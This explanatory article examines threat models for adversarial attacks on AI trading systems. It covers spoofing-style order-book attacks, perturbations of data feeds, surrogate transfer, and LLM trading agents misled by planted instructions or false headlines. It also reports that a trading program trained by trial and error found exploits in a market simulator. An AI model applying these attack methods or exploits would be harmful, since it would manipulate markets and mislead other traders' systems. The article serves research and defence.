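# Threat models for adversarial attacks on AI-driven financial markets

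## AI trading systems and what a threat model specifies

Many investment firms use machine learning to forecast prices, and some let software place the resulting orders without a person approving each one. An adversarial attack on such a system is a deliberate attempt to make it err, usually by changing the information it takes in rather than by breaking into the firm's computers. The error can lead the firm to buy or sell. Research on these attacks took off around 2014 with image recognition.

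How dangerous an attack is depends on what the attacker needs to carry it out. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, target, access, knowledge, resources and constraints, and what counts as success. Two studies can both report a working attack under quite different assumptions, with one letting the attacker rewrite the data and the other only letting them trade.

### One trade, from data to order

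A firm that trades a single stock with its own money receives a stream of data from the exchange. The stream contains every completed trade and the order book, which lists unfilled buy and sell orders by price and size. The firm's software condenses this data into a set of numbers and passes them to a forecasting model, which is trained to predict the stock's future price or the direction it will move. *The Black Tuesday Attack* (Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual inputs as past prices, trading volume, economic indicators such as interest rates, and topics in the news. Nearly all of this is public, so an outsider can train a similar model.

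Execution rules turn a forecast into a trade, for instance by buying 1,000 shares when the model's score passes a threshold and otherwise doing nothing. Other algorithms now routinely split large orders and choose where to send them. Cocksedge reports in *Beyond the Data* that about 63% of hedge funds in a 2025 survey relied on algorithms for more than half of their trading, though that figure covers algorithms of every kind, including simple ones that make no forecasts.

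Once the order reaches the exchange, it becomes market data. An unfilled order appears in the order book. A filled one appears as a trade and, if it is large, moves the price, which traders call price impact. Everyone else's software takes in the new data, and so does the firm's own a moment later. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator, explains that a big institutional order creates a pattern of steady buying, and a self-learning algorithm can learn to profit by buying ahead of it. An attacker can exploit this feedback loop because anyone who trades adds a little to the data that other people's models use.

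### Numerical forecasters, LLM trading agents and how common they are

The forecasting model in this example is a numerical forecaster, which takes in numbers and outputs a number. If the firm uses news, other software first converts it into a score. An LLM trading agent, by contrast, is a program in which a large language model reads market data and news and decides what to buy or sell. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, describe designs that split the job among several such agents, which act as analysts, researchers, managers and traders. They also count programs that only look for signals for others to trade on. For an attacker, the main difference is the input. Misleading a numerical forecaster requires changing the figures it receives, whereas an agent that reads free text can also be misled by a false headline or a planted instruction.

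Numerical forecasting is common among specialist trading firms. *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), by the Dutch regulator AFM, reports on a survey of 323 institutions in the first half of 2025, including 36 proprietary traders, which trade with their own money. Of those 36, 26 used AI or planned to within a year. Among the 26, 62% (about 16 of the 36 firms) applied it to predicting prices and 65% to tuning the parameters of trading algorithms. The survey covers only the Netherlands, a small country with a large trading industry.

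ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), a survey by the EU's markets authority, reports much lower figures. It received 728 responses in the third quarter of 2025, covering 836 uses of AI. Only 10 of these were in algorithmic trading and 3 in high-frequency trading; most of the rest were office work such as drafting, summarising and translating. The sample probably explains part of the gap. More than two fifths of the responses came from Portugal and Malta and only eight from the Netherlands, so the survey will have missed many of the firms that trade fastest. Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* also warns against treating the survey's percentages as estimates for all EU financial firms.

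Professional investors seldom let AI act alone. In an early 2026 survey of 131 asset managers worldwide by Mercer, an investment consultancy, 55% had built AI into at least one investment process. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* (2026) reports that only 5% used it for autonomous or semi-autonomous decisions on recommendations or trades. (Mercer's own summary gives 6% for "decision-making".) In the ESMA survey, 17% of uses involved AI agents, mostly for internal purposes, and 5% ran with a high degree of autonomy. Among the Dutch institutions, 78% had no plans to introduce agents within a year. These responses date from 2025 and early 2026, and because AI use is changing quickly, the adoption figures may already be somewhat low.

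Retail investors have moved faster. The American broker Robinhood opened its platform to customers' AI agents in May 2026. Robinhood (2026) announced that by 29 September more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and the agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. The tools also supply market data, so not every use is a trade. An agent can spend only the money in its separate account, and in the version built into Robinhood's app, the customer approves each trade unless they switch that setting off.

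Agent accounts still hold little money. On Robinhood's October earnings call, which 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026) reproduces in Chinese, the chief executive said they held over $250 million. The whole platform held nearly $400 billion, so the agents' share is about 0.06%. The average agent account holds roughly $1,700, or less if many customers have joined since September.

### How a small change reverses a forecast

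An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. The change itself is the perturbation. A forecaster with three inputs is enough to show the mechanism. Let the inputs be yesterday's price change, the surplus of sell orders over buy orders in the order book, and the price change over the past week, each on a scale where 1 is a typical swing. The model multiplies them by the weights 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3 and adds up the results. A positive score means "up" and a negative one "down". On a day when the inputs are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, the score is

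0.5 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = +0.05,

and the forecast is "up". Now move every input by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score, which means the two price changes go down and the surplus of sell orders goes up:

0.5 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = −0.07.

The forecast is now "down". The score fell by 0.12, which is the step of 0.1 times the sum of the weights' absolute values (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2). The choice of direction matters, because only two of the eight ways to move the three inputs up or down by 0.1 reverse this forecast.

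More inputs make the attack easier. If the model has 300 inputs instead of three, each with a weight of 0.4 or −0.4, a change of 0.001 per input is enough to lower the score by 0.12. This comparison slightly overstates the attacker's advantage, because a model with more inputs also tends to produce larger scores. If the inputs vary independently, the typical score grows with the square root of their number, while the worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number. With 100 times as many inputs, the typical score is ten times larger and the worst-case shift is 100 times larger, so the attacker still gains a factor of ten. Random noise of the same size gains no such advantage, because its effects on the score mostly cancel.

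Real forecasting models are not linear, but they behave roughly linearly over very small changes. The fast gradient sign method, which Hofweber and colleagues describe as the most straightforward way to construct an adversarial example, relies on this. It works out whether slightly increasing each input would push the output towards or away from the wrong answer, then moves every input by the same small amount in the direction that favours the wrong answer. In the best-known demonstration, such a change caused a model to label a picture of a panda as a gibbon, although the picture looked the same to people. An untargeted attack aims to produce any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims to produce a particular one, such as a strong recommendation to sell. Some perturbations also cause errors in models other than the one they were built on, which researchers call transfer.

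Attacks on market models face a difficulty that attacks on image models do not. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish an adversarial example that exists only as synthetic data from one that somebody has "realized" by making the world match it. For a stock price forecaster, that means making actual prices take the required values. The attacker cannot change last week's price, and one purchase may shift several inputs at once, some of them in the wrong direction.

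Adversarial examples are only one family of attack. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on financial AI into seventeen subtypes by the stage at which the attacker interferes. Six target a model's training and updating, for example by flipping labels in its training data so that it learns the wrong patterns, or by planting a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour later. Four target a finished model as it produces outputs, and the three-input example would fall here. The other seven target daily operation and include prompt injection, which plants text that a language model treats as an instruction, and deepfakes used to get past identity checks.

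The survey covers finance as a whole, and many of its examples come from credit scoring and fraud detection. Its central argument is still relevant to trading. Financial systems keep reusing a model's outputs as later inputs, so a small error can persist and grow. Zeng and colleagues exclude broader economic analysis, so the survey is better evidence that models can fail than that markets would fail as a result.

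### The fields of a threat model

Knowing the name of an attack leaves most of the practical questions about it unanswered. The table lists the fields a threat model must include, filled in for an invented attack on the three-input forecaster.

| Field | What it states | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the attacker wants to happen | A trading firm misjudges one stock |
| Target | The system under attack | The firm's three-input forecaster |
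| Access | Where the attacker can change what the system takes in | All three numbers, in the firm's data feed |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the system | The exact weights |
| Resources | Money, computing power, skill and time | One computer and no trading capital |
| Constraints | Limits the attacker has to respect | No input may move by more than 0.1 |
| Success measure | The result that counts as a success | The forecast changes from "up" to "down" |

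On these assumptions the attack succeeds, as the arithmetic above showed. Suppose only the access field changes, so that the attacker can place orders on the exchange but cannot alter the data feed. The order book is then the only input the attacker can influence, because yesterday's and last week's price changes are already fixed. Moving it by the permitted 0.1 lowers the score by 0.04, to +0.01, and the forecast stays "up". Changing the forecast would require moving that input by more than 0.125, which the constraint forbids, so this attacker cannot exploit the model even though it is as fragile as before.

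Changing the measure of success can also reverse the verdict. Suppose the attacker has access to the data feed again, but the firm's execution rules sell only when the score drops below −0.10. The attack still pushes the score to −0.07 and turns the forecast to "down", yet the firm sells nothing. The attack is a success if the study counts changed forecasts and a failure if it counts trades. A published attack success rate is the share of trials that meet the study's own definition of success, so it means little to a reader who hasn't checked that definition.

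An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the model's internals, here the weights, and black-box if not. LLM trading agents give attackers more forms of access. Wang and Saxena distinguish attacks on the information an agent reads from attacks on the agent itself, through its instructions, tools or memory. They also include cases where a compromised agent disturbs the market through its own trades. Defences against these attacks seem limited, as only 23% of the institutions in the AFM survey had security measures aimed specifically at weaknesses of AI, such as poisoned training data or adversarial inputs.

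### Four levels of harm

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system spreads and harms the wider economy. Writers on AI and markets often use the term more loosely. The AFM study of capital markets, for example, calls poisoned data a systemic risk mainly because one attack could trigger a cascade of trading within seconds. Such a cascade might or might not do lasting damage outside the market, so it helps to distinguish four levels.

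The lowest level of harm is to one trader, who loses money because their model errs. Experiments on a single model can establish this harm if they follow the error through to a trade. The next level is a fall in one stock, which requires either that the misled orders be large relative to other orders in that stock or that other people join in. Such a fall can happen without AI. Wang and Saxena recount how a fake press release in 2000 cut Emulex's value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

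In a market-wide fall, many stocks drop together, so something must connect them, perhaps a shared source of news, similar models at many firms, or forced selling. The closest recent case in the AFM study began with a rise. In April 2025 an account on X with just over 1,100 followers posted falsely that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, swung from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%, and then gave the gain back. The AFM attributes the speed partly to trading models that took in the rumour, but it does not separate their buying from people's or show that whoever wrote the post meant to move prices.

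Damage to the economy is the highest level and the only one that fits the strict definition of systemic risk. The AFM describes in general terms how capital markets support the economy by helping companies raise money, letting investors share risk, and directing savings to productive uses. Hofweber and colleagues propose that small manipulations of individual stocks could bring down a whole index and damage the economy by destroying wealth and tightening public budgets. For that to happen, the manipulations would first have to cause harm at each of the lower levels, and the fall in the index would have to last. If the index recovers within the hour, companies can still raise money the next morning, although anyone who sold at the bottom keeps the loss.

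## Access by placing orders on the exchange

An attacker who can only place orders has the weakest form of access to price data. It is also the most common form, because it requires only a brokerage account. The usual tool is the limit order, an offer to buy shares at or below a stated price or to sell them at or above one. If nobody accepts the price, the order waits in the order book, where it becomes part of the data that other people's models use as input.

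Placing orders gives attackers unusually direct access to a trading model, because each order reaches the model exactly as they placed it. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2021) points out that someone attacking an image system often has to alter a physical object, such as a stop sign, and hope that the change still works when seen through a camera. Attackers on an exchange can add orders and cancel their own, but they can remove other people's shares from the book only by trading against them. They also cannot change past prices, which is why the attacker who could only place orders failed against the three-input forecaster.

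### Spoofing and US law

Traders were spoofing long before anyone trained a neural network on order book data. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to give a false impression of supply or demand. For example, a spoofer who wants to sell places large buy orders, sells once the price has risen, and then cancels the buy orders. Goldblum and colleagues regard such orders as crude, hand-made adversarial perturbations.

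American law treats futures and shares differently. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans spoofing by name on the futures exchanges and swap platforms that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees. Under the CFTC's guidance, *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), the trader must have meant to cancel the order before anyone traded against it, so reckless trading does not qualify. But a single instance can break the law, a partly filled order can still count, and the CFTC need not prove that the trader meant to manipulate the price. Michael Coscia, who ran a high-frequency trading firm, was convicted in 2015 and argued on appeal that the ban was too vague to enforce. The appeals court upheld his conviction and the Supreme Court declined the case in 2018, as Paul Weiss' *Anti-Spoofing Enforcement 2018 Year in Review* recounts. Bloomberg Law's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000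 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026) reports a May 2026 settlement over Treasury futures in which the trader neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

For shares, the authorities rely on general bans on fraud and manipulation. The SEC (2026), the American securities regulator, used them in June 2026 against Mingran Wang, a day trader in California. It alleged spoofing in more than 150 thinly traded American depositary receipts, which are certificates that represent foreign shares. Wang also pleaded guilty to securities fraud in a parallel criminal case. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) puts the total at more than 3,000 instances over about three years, with proceeds of about $1.3 million, or roughly $400 per instance. The case is good evidence that unfilled orders can move a real price, at least where trading is so thin that one order makes up much of the visible supply or demand. It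 does not show whether the traders who responded were people or programs.

An attacker who places adversarial orders intending to cancel them before they are filled is spoofing in the ordinary sense. If the attacker is willing to let the orders fill, the conduct may fall outside that definition, though the general bans on market manipulation could still apply.

### A forecaster that reads one average

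In a paper first circulated in 2020, Goldblum and colleagues tested whether such orders could mislead trained models. They chose high-frequency trading partly because it leaves no time for a person to step in. Their data came from the Nasdaq order books of Ford, General Electric and Nvidia during the first hour of each trading day in September and October 2019. For each stock, they trained models on 16 days of data and tested them on four. Each model used one minute of data to predict whether the price ten seconds later would be higher, lower or about the same. The researchers set the boundaries so that "about the same" covered a third of the training cases, which makes a random guess 33.3% accurate.

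The models see only a summary of the book. Each snapshot lists the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices, with the number of shares at each. The researchers reduce all of this to the size-weighted average price: they multiply each price by its number of shares, add up the results and divide by the total number of shares. Suppose the book holds just two orders, one to buy 300 shares at $9.00 and one to sell 100 shares at $9.02. The average is

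(300 × 9.00 + 100 × 9.02) / 400 = $9.005.

An attacker who offers another 100 shares at $9.02 raises the average to $9.008, even though nobody has traded and the best buying and selling prices have not moved. Offering those 100 shares at $9.11 instead raises the average to $9.026, a change seven times as large. The model's only input is these averages, one for each snapshot. Snapshots arrive every hundredth of a second, so the model receives 6,000 averages a minute.

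The researchers trained a linear classifier, a multilayer perceptron and an LSTM (long short-term memory network) on each stock. The linear classifier works much like the three-input forecaster. The multilayer perceptron is a plain neural network with four hidden layers. The LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps.

An attacker also needs to know how long each order will stay in the book. The researchers wrote a simulator that adds the attacker's shares to every later snapshot at the same price. When the historical data show a trade at that price, the simulator treats the attacker's order as filled and removes it. The simulator is differentiable, which means that the attacker can calculate how a few more shares at any given price and moment would change the model's error. The attack is then a search for the list of orders *a*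 that solves

maximise L(f(SWA(x + δ)), y), subject to C(a) ≤ $100,000.

x is the historical order book, and δ is what the attacker's orders add to it after the simulator carries them forward. SWA is the size-weighted average, f is the forecasting model and y is the correct answer. The loss L grows as the model's output moves away from y. C(a) is the capital the attacker would need if every order were filled. The search adjusts the orders in small steps that raise the loss, rounds them to whole shares, and stops when the forecast becomes wrong or the orders exceed the capital limit.

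An attacker needs capital to place the orders, but the average attack cost less than a dollar before fees, because few orders fill within a minute and prices then rise about as often as they fall.

### Results when the attacker knows the future

The table gives the full results. Changes are in percentage points, the capital is the average for successful attacks, and the last column compares the attacker's shares with all the shares on the order book.

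| Stock | Model | Accuracy | Change with random orders | Change under attack | Capital | Share of book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.7% | −0.3 | −18.0 | $26,808 | 0.4% |
| Ford | Perceptron | 36.6% | −3.4 | −29.3 | $24,055 | 0.4% |
| Ford | LSTM | 36.4% | −0.9 | −14.6 | $10,340 | under 0.1% |
| General Electric | Linear | 36.4% | −1.4 | −16.9 | $34,513 | 0.6% |
| General Electric | Perceptron | 36.9% | −3.2 | −27.0 | $23,853 | 0.4% |
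| General Electric | LSTM | 35.7% | −2.6 | −15.1 | $12,580 | under 0.1% |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.2% | +3.3 | −5.2 | $53,805 | 2.5% |
| Nvidia | Perceptron | 35.7% | −1.3 | −8.1 | $49,556 | 2.4% |
| Nvidia | LSTM | 37.1% | −1.2 | −1.6 | $5,327 | under 0.1% |

On Ford, the attack cut the perceptron's accuracy from 36.6% to 7.2%, overturning about 80% of the forecasts the model would have got right. Random orders worth more than $2 million lowered the same model's accuracy by only 3.4 points. The choice of orders mattered much more than their dollar value, as expected from the arithmetic of the three-input forecaster.

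Nvidia was harder to attack because its shares were expensive and traded less. A share cost about $180, against $9 for Ford, so the $100,000 limit covered roughly 550 Nvidia shares or 11,000 Ford shares. Nvidia's trading volume was also about a fifth of Ford's. The attacker can add only whole shares, so each addition moved Nvidia's average in a large step, and the search could not make the fine adjustments it depends on. Goldblum and colleagues suspect that other stocks with a high price and low volume would be similarly hard to attack, at least for models that use this average. The linear Nvidia model had beaten guessing by only 0.8 points, and the random orders raised its accuracy by 3.3 points, so it had probably learned very little.

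Goldblum and colleagues say that these attacks pose no real security threat. The attacker must know the correct answer to push the model away from it, and that answer is not known until ten seconds later. The attacker also searches over the whole minute at once, so the opening orders can depend on trades that have not happened yet. The attacker needs the model's exact design and weights as well, which a trading firm would keep secret.

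### Orders prepared in advance

A more realistic version uses a universal perturbation, a single sequence of orders that the attacker computes from old data and then applies to unseen days. The sequence refers to positions in the book, such as the third-best selling price, so the attacker does not need to know future prices. It is also targeted, so the attacker can anticipate what the victim will do. The researchers computed the sequence on a surrogate, a model the attacker trains to stand in for the unknown target, so the attacker does not need the victim's weights. They also penalised large orders, which kept the attacker's shares at around 1% of the book.

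| Ford model under attack | Fooled by orders built on the linear model | Fooled by orders built on the perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Perceptron | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.2% | 40.5% |

Orders designed against the perceptron made up just 0.8% of the shares on the book, yet they fooled the perceptron 36% of the time and the LSTM, a different kind of network, 40% of the time. The LSTM had seemed fairly robust in the earlier test, but Goldblum and colleagues suspect that its structure had merely hidden the information needed to search for effective orders. The size of the orders mattered little. In one comparison, a sequence without the penalty took up 3.8% of the book and fooled the victim model on 157 of 341 inputs, while a penalised sequence took up 0.9% and fooled it on 123. The orders create a brief dip or peak in the average, which apparently works because the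 models have learned to predict that such movements will reverse.

These fooling rates count only cases in which the model's original forecast was correct and differed from the one the attacker wanted. The perceptron was correct 36.6% of the time. If its correct forecasts were spread evenly over the three classes, about 24% of all its forecasts would qualify, and a 36% fooling rate would amount to roughly 9% of the total. The attack presumably also changed some forecasts that were already wrong, and it would have corrected a few of them by accident.

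The transfer test was also fairly easy because the surrogate and victim models read the same single input for the same stock, over a window of the same length. An attacker facing a real firm would have to guess all of this.

### How weak were the victims?

The best Ford model beat chance by 3.2 points, but even profitable forecasters typically have an edge of only a few points, according to Goldblum and colleagues. A model that can barely tell the three outcomes apart will often give them nearly equal scores, so a small change to its input is enough to change the forecast. A firm that trades only on its most confident forecasts would probably be harder to mislead. The study cannot confirm this because it counts changed forecasts but does not measure any resulting trades or losses. The forecasts are also for the size-weighted average, which is not a price at which anyone can buy or sell.

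A more specific weakness of the average is that an order moves it more the further its price is from the rest of the book, as the two-order example showed. These distant orders are also the least likely to be filled, so the safest orders for the attacker are the most effective. Goldblum and colleagues did observe that their attacks were concentrated at the fringes of the book.

More recent work on real order flow suggests that other models would behave differently. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a small network on bitcoin and ether orders from the exchange Coinbase to predict the price change over the next second. Its inputs take account of each order's size, age and distance from the market price. Adding a large hypothetical buy order pushed the forecast up, but the effect faded as the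 order moved away from the best price. A spoofer therefore faces a trade-off, because an order close to the market has more influence and is also more likely to be filled. (The evidence on distance is not entirely one-sided. Fabre and Challet cite a 2022 model by Tao and colleagues in which orders deeper in the book did not steadily lose influence.)

Fabre and Challet examined 88 million bitcoin orders from four days in December 2024 and calculated whether each would have helped a spoofer with a small genuine order on the other side. Of the 8.6 million orders worth at least $4,500, 31% would have. This is an estimate of the opportunity for spoofing, based on one model's forecasts, not of how many orders were spoofs. In the second after a suspicious large order, the price moved in the spoofer's favour by an average of only 15 cents per $10,000, compared with 5 cents after other large orders.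 Some of that movement may have happened anyway, since people also place large orders when they have good reason to expect a rise.

Goldblum and colleagues also simplify how orders are filled. They treat an attacker's order as filled as soon as any trade takes place at its price, whereas on a real exchange it would wait behind earlier orders. Waiting could help the attacker, because the order would distort the average for longer, or hurt the attacker, because the order might be filled when the attacker least wants it. Simplified rules like this remain common. *Probabilistic Limit Order Book Forecasting with Conditional Diffusion Models* (2026), which tests whether forecasts can help a trader sell bitcoin, counts a waiting order as filled if the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices reaches its price, or if enough of the queue at that price disappears.

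### Markets that respond to the attacker

The most serious omission is that traders in the replayed historical data do not react to the attacker. In a real market, some might follow the false signal, which would strengthen the attack, while others might trade against it.

Miot (2021), in *Adversarial trading*, built a toy market in which other participants do respond. The market is an agent-based model, in which simple simulated traders interact by fixed rules. Forty investors, about half always buying and half always selling, trade alongside one market maker, who always offers to both buy and sell. The market maker raises its prices when the order book holds more buy orders than sell orders and lowers them when it holds fewer. The attacker doesn't know this rule, so it trains a surrogate model to predict the next price movement from the visible book, with about 70% precision. It then uses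 the fast gradient sign method to choose whether to place small buy or sell orders.

Miot ran a million trading rounds for each of three set-ups. Without an attacker, the market maker earned 177,000 on average. It earned 67% of that with the attacker present, and 71% with a trader who placed similar orders at random. Random orders therefore did almost as much damage as the attack, unlike in the Ford results. The medians were closer still, at 92% and 95% of the undisturbed figure. With the attacker present, the ordinary investors' average loss fell from 4,000 to 2,000. Miot's conclusion that adversarial trading can harm others in a working market is fair, but the market maker followed a rule that took the order book at face value, and the attacker lost about 50,000 on average.

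Agent-based markets are also hard to match to real ones. Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023) explain in *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* that exchange data are anonymous, so they don't show how individual traders behave. As an alternative, they studied a simulator that learns from historical data to generate the next order, given the recent state of the book. The simulator's input includes an outside trader's actions, so the simulated market can respond to them.

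The simulator was also easy to exploit. It relied heavily on the balance between buy and sell orders at the best prices, so a trader who kept a large buy order near the top of the book could push the simulated price up, accumulate shares as it rose and sell them at a profit. Another strategy exploited how the simulator priced new orders relative to the current best price, which let one small order shift the prices of later ones. When the researchers trained a simple trading program by trial and error, it found a mixture of profitable strategies by itself.

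Coletta and colleagues stress that their orders were not spoofing, since the orders had a reasonable chance of being filled and were never cancelled merely to avoid a trade. The target was the simulator, and they worried that firms would train trading programs on profits that don't exist in real markets. Giving the simulator a wider range of inputs reduced the first strategy to roughly breaking even. Removing the exploited input stopped the strategy, but simulated prices then drifted more than 20% from the day's opening level. As a compromise, they had the simulator measure the balance at a randomly chosen depth, which made the strategy lose money and kept the drift to around 10%.

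Newer simulators still respond unrealistically to orders. In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted series of 100 purchases or sales into simulated trading in five Nasdaq stocks. Replayed history showed no measurable response, as expected, while five neural simulators all responded too strongly. For AMD, the effect on price was four to seventeen times what studies of real markets would predict. Real prices typically reverse about a third of such a movement soon after the trading stops, but none of the simulators showed a credible reversal.

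Replayed data therefore doesn't react to an attack tested on it, and an attack tested in a learned simulator may look far more powerful than it would be on an exchange. Nigmatulin and colleagues used orders that trade immediately, so their figures don't directly measure the response to a large order left waiting in the book. The bias may be worse for waiting orders, because in the simulator that Coletta and colleagues examined, such orders moved the price more than immediate trades did, which the researchers had not expected.

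## Access to the data feed or the trading software

Orders on an exchange are public, and they can cost an attacker money if they fill. An attacker who can alter a trader's data feed avoids both problems, because the market itself is unchanged and only the victim sees false prices. The attacker can also change every number the forecasting model takes in, as in the first attack on the three-input forecaster. But the attacker has to break into someone's systems or already control them.

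### Three positions between the market and the trader

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021; first circulated in 2020) examines this kind of access. In its set-up, a discount broker sends customers minute-by-minute stock prices and executes their orders, and each customer's program uses the prices to forecast the next few minutes. The attacker may be an intruder who alters the data on its way from the broker to a single trading program, affecting only that program. The attacker may also be a dishonest broker, who can mislead every trader who takes prices from it. An intruder who compromises the broker can reach the same traders by altering the data it sends out without the broker's knowledge.

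An attacker in any one of these positions can reach only part of the market. Someone who compromises a broker can't alter the data of a firm that receives it straight from the exchange, like the one in the opening example. The agent accounts at Robinhood are more exposed because the broker's own tools supply them with market data. Anyone who compromised such a broker could mislead many agents at once, though these accounts still hold little money.

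### One perturbation for six weeks of prices

Nehemya and colleagues used one-minute data on large American stocks from September 2017 to February 2018. Each forecast uses a 25-minute window, which the software divides into five blocks of five minutes. For each block, the software calculates the average price, how much prices varied and whether they trended up or down, and it turns the results into 17 inputs. The researchers trained three neural networks on these inputs: a plain network with five hidden layers, a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in a sequence, and a recurrent network with LSTM layers. Each predicts whether the price will rise or fall over the next five minutes.

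The attacker doesn't know what prices will arrive, so they compute a universal perturbation *v* from old data and add it to the live feed. The search looks for a *v* that satisfies

f(x + v) = "up" for at least a share δ of the old windows x, with ‖v‖ ≤ ε.

Here f is the forecasting model, ‖v‖ is the overall size of the change, and the attacker chooses δ and ε. The search goes through the old windows in batches. When f predicts "up" for too few windows in a batch, the search finds the smallest extra change that would fix this, adds it to *v*, and shrinks *v* if it exceeds the limit. The researchers computed their perturbations from 120 windows on three trading days in early January 2018, then tested them on 200 windows from each of the next six weeks, half followed by a rise and half by a fall.

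The perturbations changed prices by about 0.02%, or less than four cents on a $141 share. Across Google, Amazon, BlackRock, IBM and Apple, the models forecast "up" for more than 92% of the altered windows on average. Random changes of the same size moved the share of "up" forecasts by no more than two percentage points on average.

The models would probably have forecast "up" for about half of the windows anyway, and the 92% includes these. On that assumption, the attack reversed about 84% of the "down" forecasts. A further test on 15 stocks supports this estimate, because the attack changed roughly 40% to 44% of all forecasts. Random noise of a few hundredths of a percent also changed 16% to 18% of them, but in both directions, so the effects cancelled. Nehemya and colleagues define the measure in this test as the share of inputs misclassified, but it must count changed forecasts, because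 the models were wrong about a third of the time even without noise.

The attack tended to weaken as the weeks passed. It was least effective in the week of 2 to 8 February 2018, apparently because the market fell sharply several times that week and the researchers had built the perturbations on data from calmer days.

Perturbations built on one network worked almost as well on the other two. For IBM and Apple, about 93% to 95% of the altered windows produced the forecast the attacker wanted. Nehemya and colleagues suggest that shared preprocessing explains this, since all three models used some of the same code to turn prices into inputs. The models also had the same training data. The test shows that an attacker does not need to know which kind of network the victim uses if the rest of the victim's system is nearly the same as the attacker's copy.

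### What the small perturbation gains

Anyone in these three positions could send a wrong price instead. A false report of a 5% jump would probably mislead many trading programs without any adversarial computation, but some programs filter out abnormal prices, and a customer might complain. The small perturbation can pass for an ordinary data error, so the attacker may be able to use it repeatedly. Nehemya and colleagues compared it only with random noise, so their experiment doesn't show how much more effective it is than a simpler trick, such as tilting the last few prices slightly upwards.

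A dishonest broker has even less need of it, because the broker receives customers' orders before the market does and could trade ahead of them. Trading ahead is also illegal, but it requires no forecasting model.

It is also unclear how the attacker would make money. A misled customer still buys at the true market price, which is roughly as likely to rise as to fall, so one false forecast costs the customer little on average beyond fees and a missed opportunity. The attacker could profit if the victims' combined buying moved the price. Nehemya and colleagues argue that a compromised broker could cause such a price movement, and that it could spread to traders whose data were correct, but they did not simulate trades or price impact.

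### Could a deployed model be that accurate?

The three models correctly forecast the direction of five-minute price moves 65.6% to 68.3% of the time on the test data. That would be remarkable for models that use only recent prices and volumes. *How and When are High-Frequency Stock Returns Predictable?* (Aït-Sahalia, Fan and colleagues, 2022) used 117 predictors built from two years of trades and quotes for about 100 of the largest American stocks. Its forecasts for the next five seconds were correct about 64% of the time. For Intel, chosen as a typical stock, the forecasts were no better than chance once the horizon reached five minutes.

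Other results also make 66% to 68% look high. *Fast Learning in Quantitative Finance with Extreme Learning Machine* (2025) reports about 53% to 55% for five-minute moves in one Chinese bank's shares, using order book data as well as prices. Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R² and Directional Accuracy*, puts the usual range in financial forecasting at 55% to 60%. Zhang also derives a formula that links a model's accuracy *p* to R², the share of the variation in price changes that it explains:

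R² = κ(2p − 1)².

The formula assumes that the model is no more likely to be right about large moves than about small ones. The constant κ depends on how often extreme moves occur, and Zhang estimates it at 0.55 for daily changes in the S&P 500. With that value, an accuracy of 67% over five minutes implies an R² of about 6%. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues explained only about 4% of the variation over 30 seconds. The comparison is rough because κ may differ for five-minute moves.

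*From orders to prices* (2020) provides contrary evidence, reporting that a statistical model of the order book was just under 75% accurate at five minutes. However, the model forecasts the returns of a buying strategy and a selling strategy rather than simple price changes, and one of the stocks had only 19 test forecasts.

Averaging may explain the high figure. Suppose that Nehemya and colleagues trained their models to predict the change from one five-minute average to the next. If prices trended upwards during the last block, they ended it above that block's average. The next block starts from this higher point, so its average will probably be higher too, even if prices move at random. For independent, normally distributed one-minute changes, the correlation between the trend in the last five closing prices and the next change in the average is 0.53. A forecaster that just followed the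 trend would then be right with probability

1/2 + arcsin(0.53)/π ≈ 0.68.

Nobody could profit from such a forecast, because traders cannot buy at an average that has already passed. Nehemya and colleagues describe the target only as the price movement at the end of the next five minutes, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, the attack worked by disguising a short trend, and we can infer little from it about models that detect less obvious patterns.

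### Detectors, retraining and several feeds

Nehemya and colleagues tested two kinds of defence, both under the unrealistic assumption that the defender already knew the exact perturbation. They first trained detectors to recognise altered data. A simple detector, which compares each window with similar past windows, failed to find the altered ones. A neural network found more of them but also raised many false alarms. Both got worse over time. To recognise a change this small, a detector needs a good model of how prices normally behave, and building one is much the same problem as forecasting prices.

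The second defence was to retrain the forecasting models on correctly labelled altered windows. When these made up 40% of the retraining data, the attack's success rate fell from over 90% to around 70%, but accuracy on clean data fell from almost 70% to a little under 60%. A coin toss would score 50% on both measures, so the defence removed about half of both the attack's effect and the models' advantage over chance, a trade-off few trading firms would accept.

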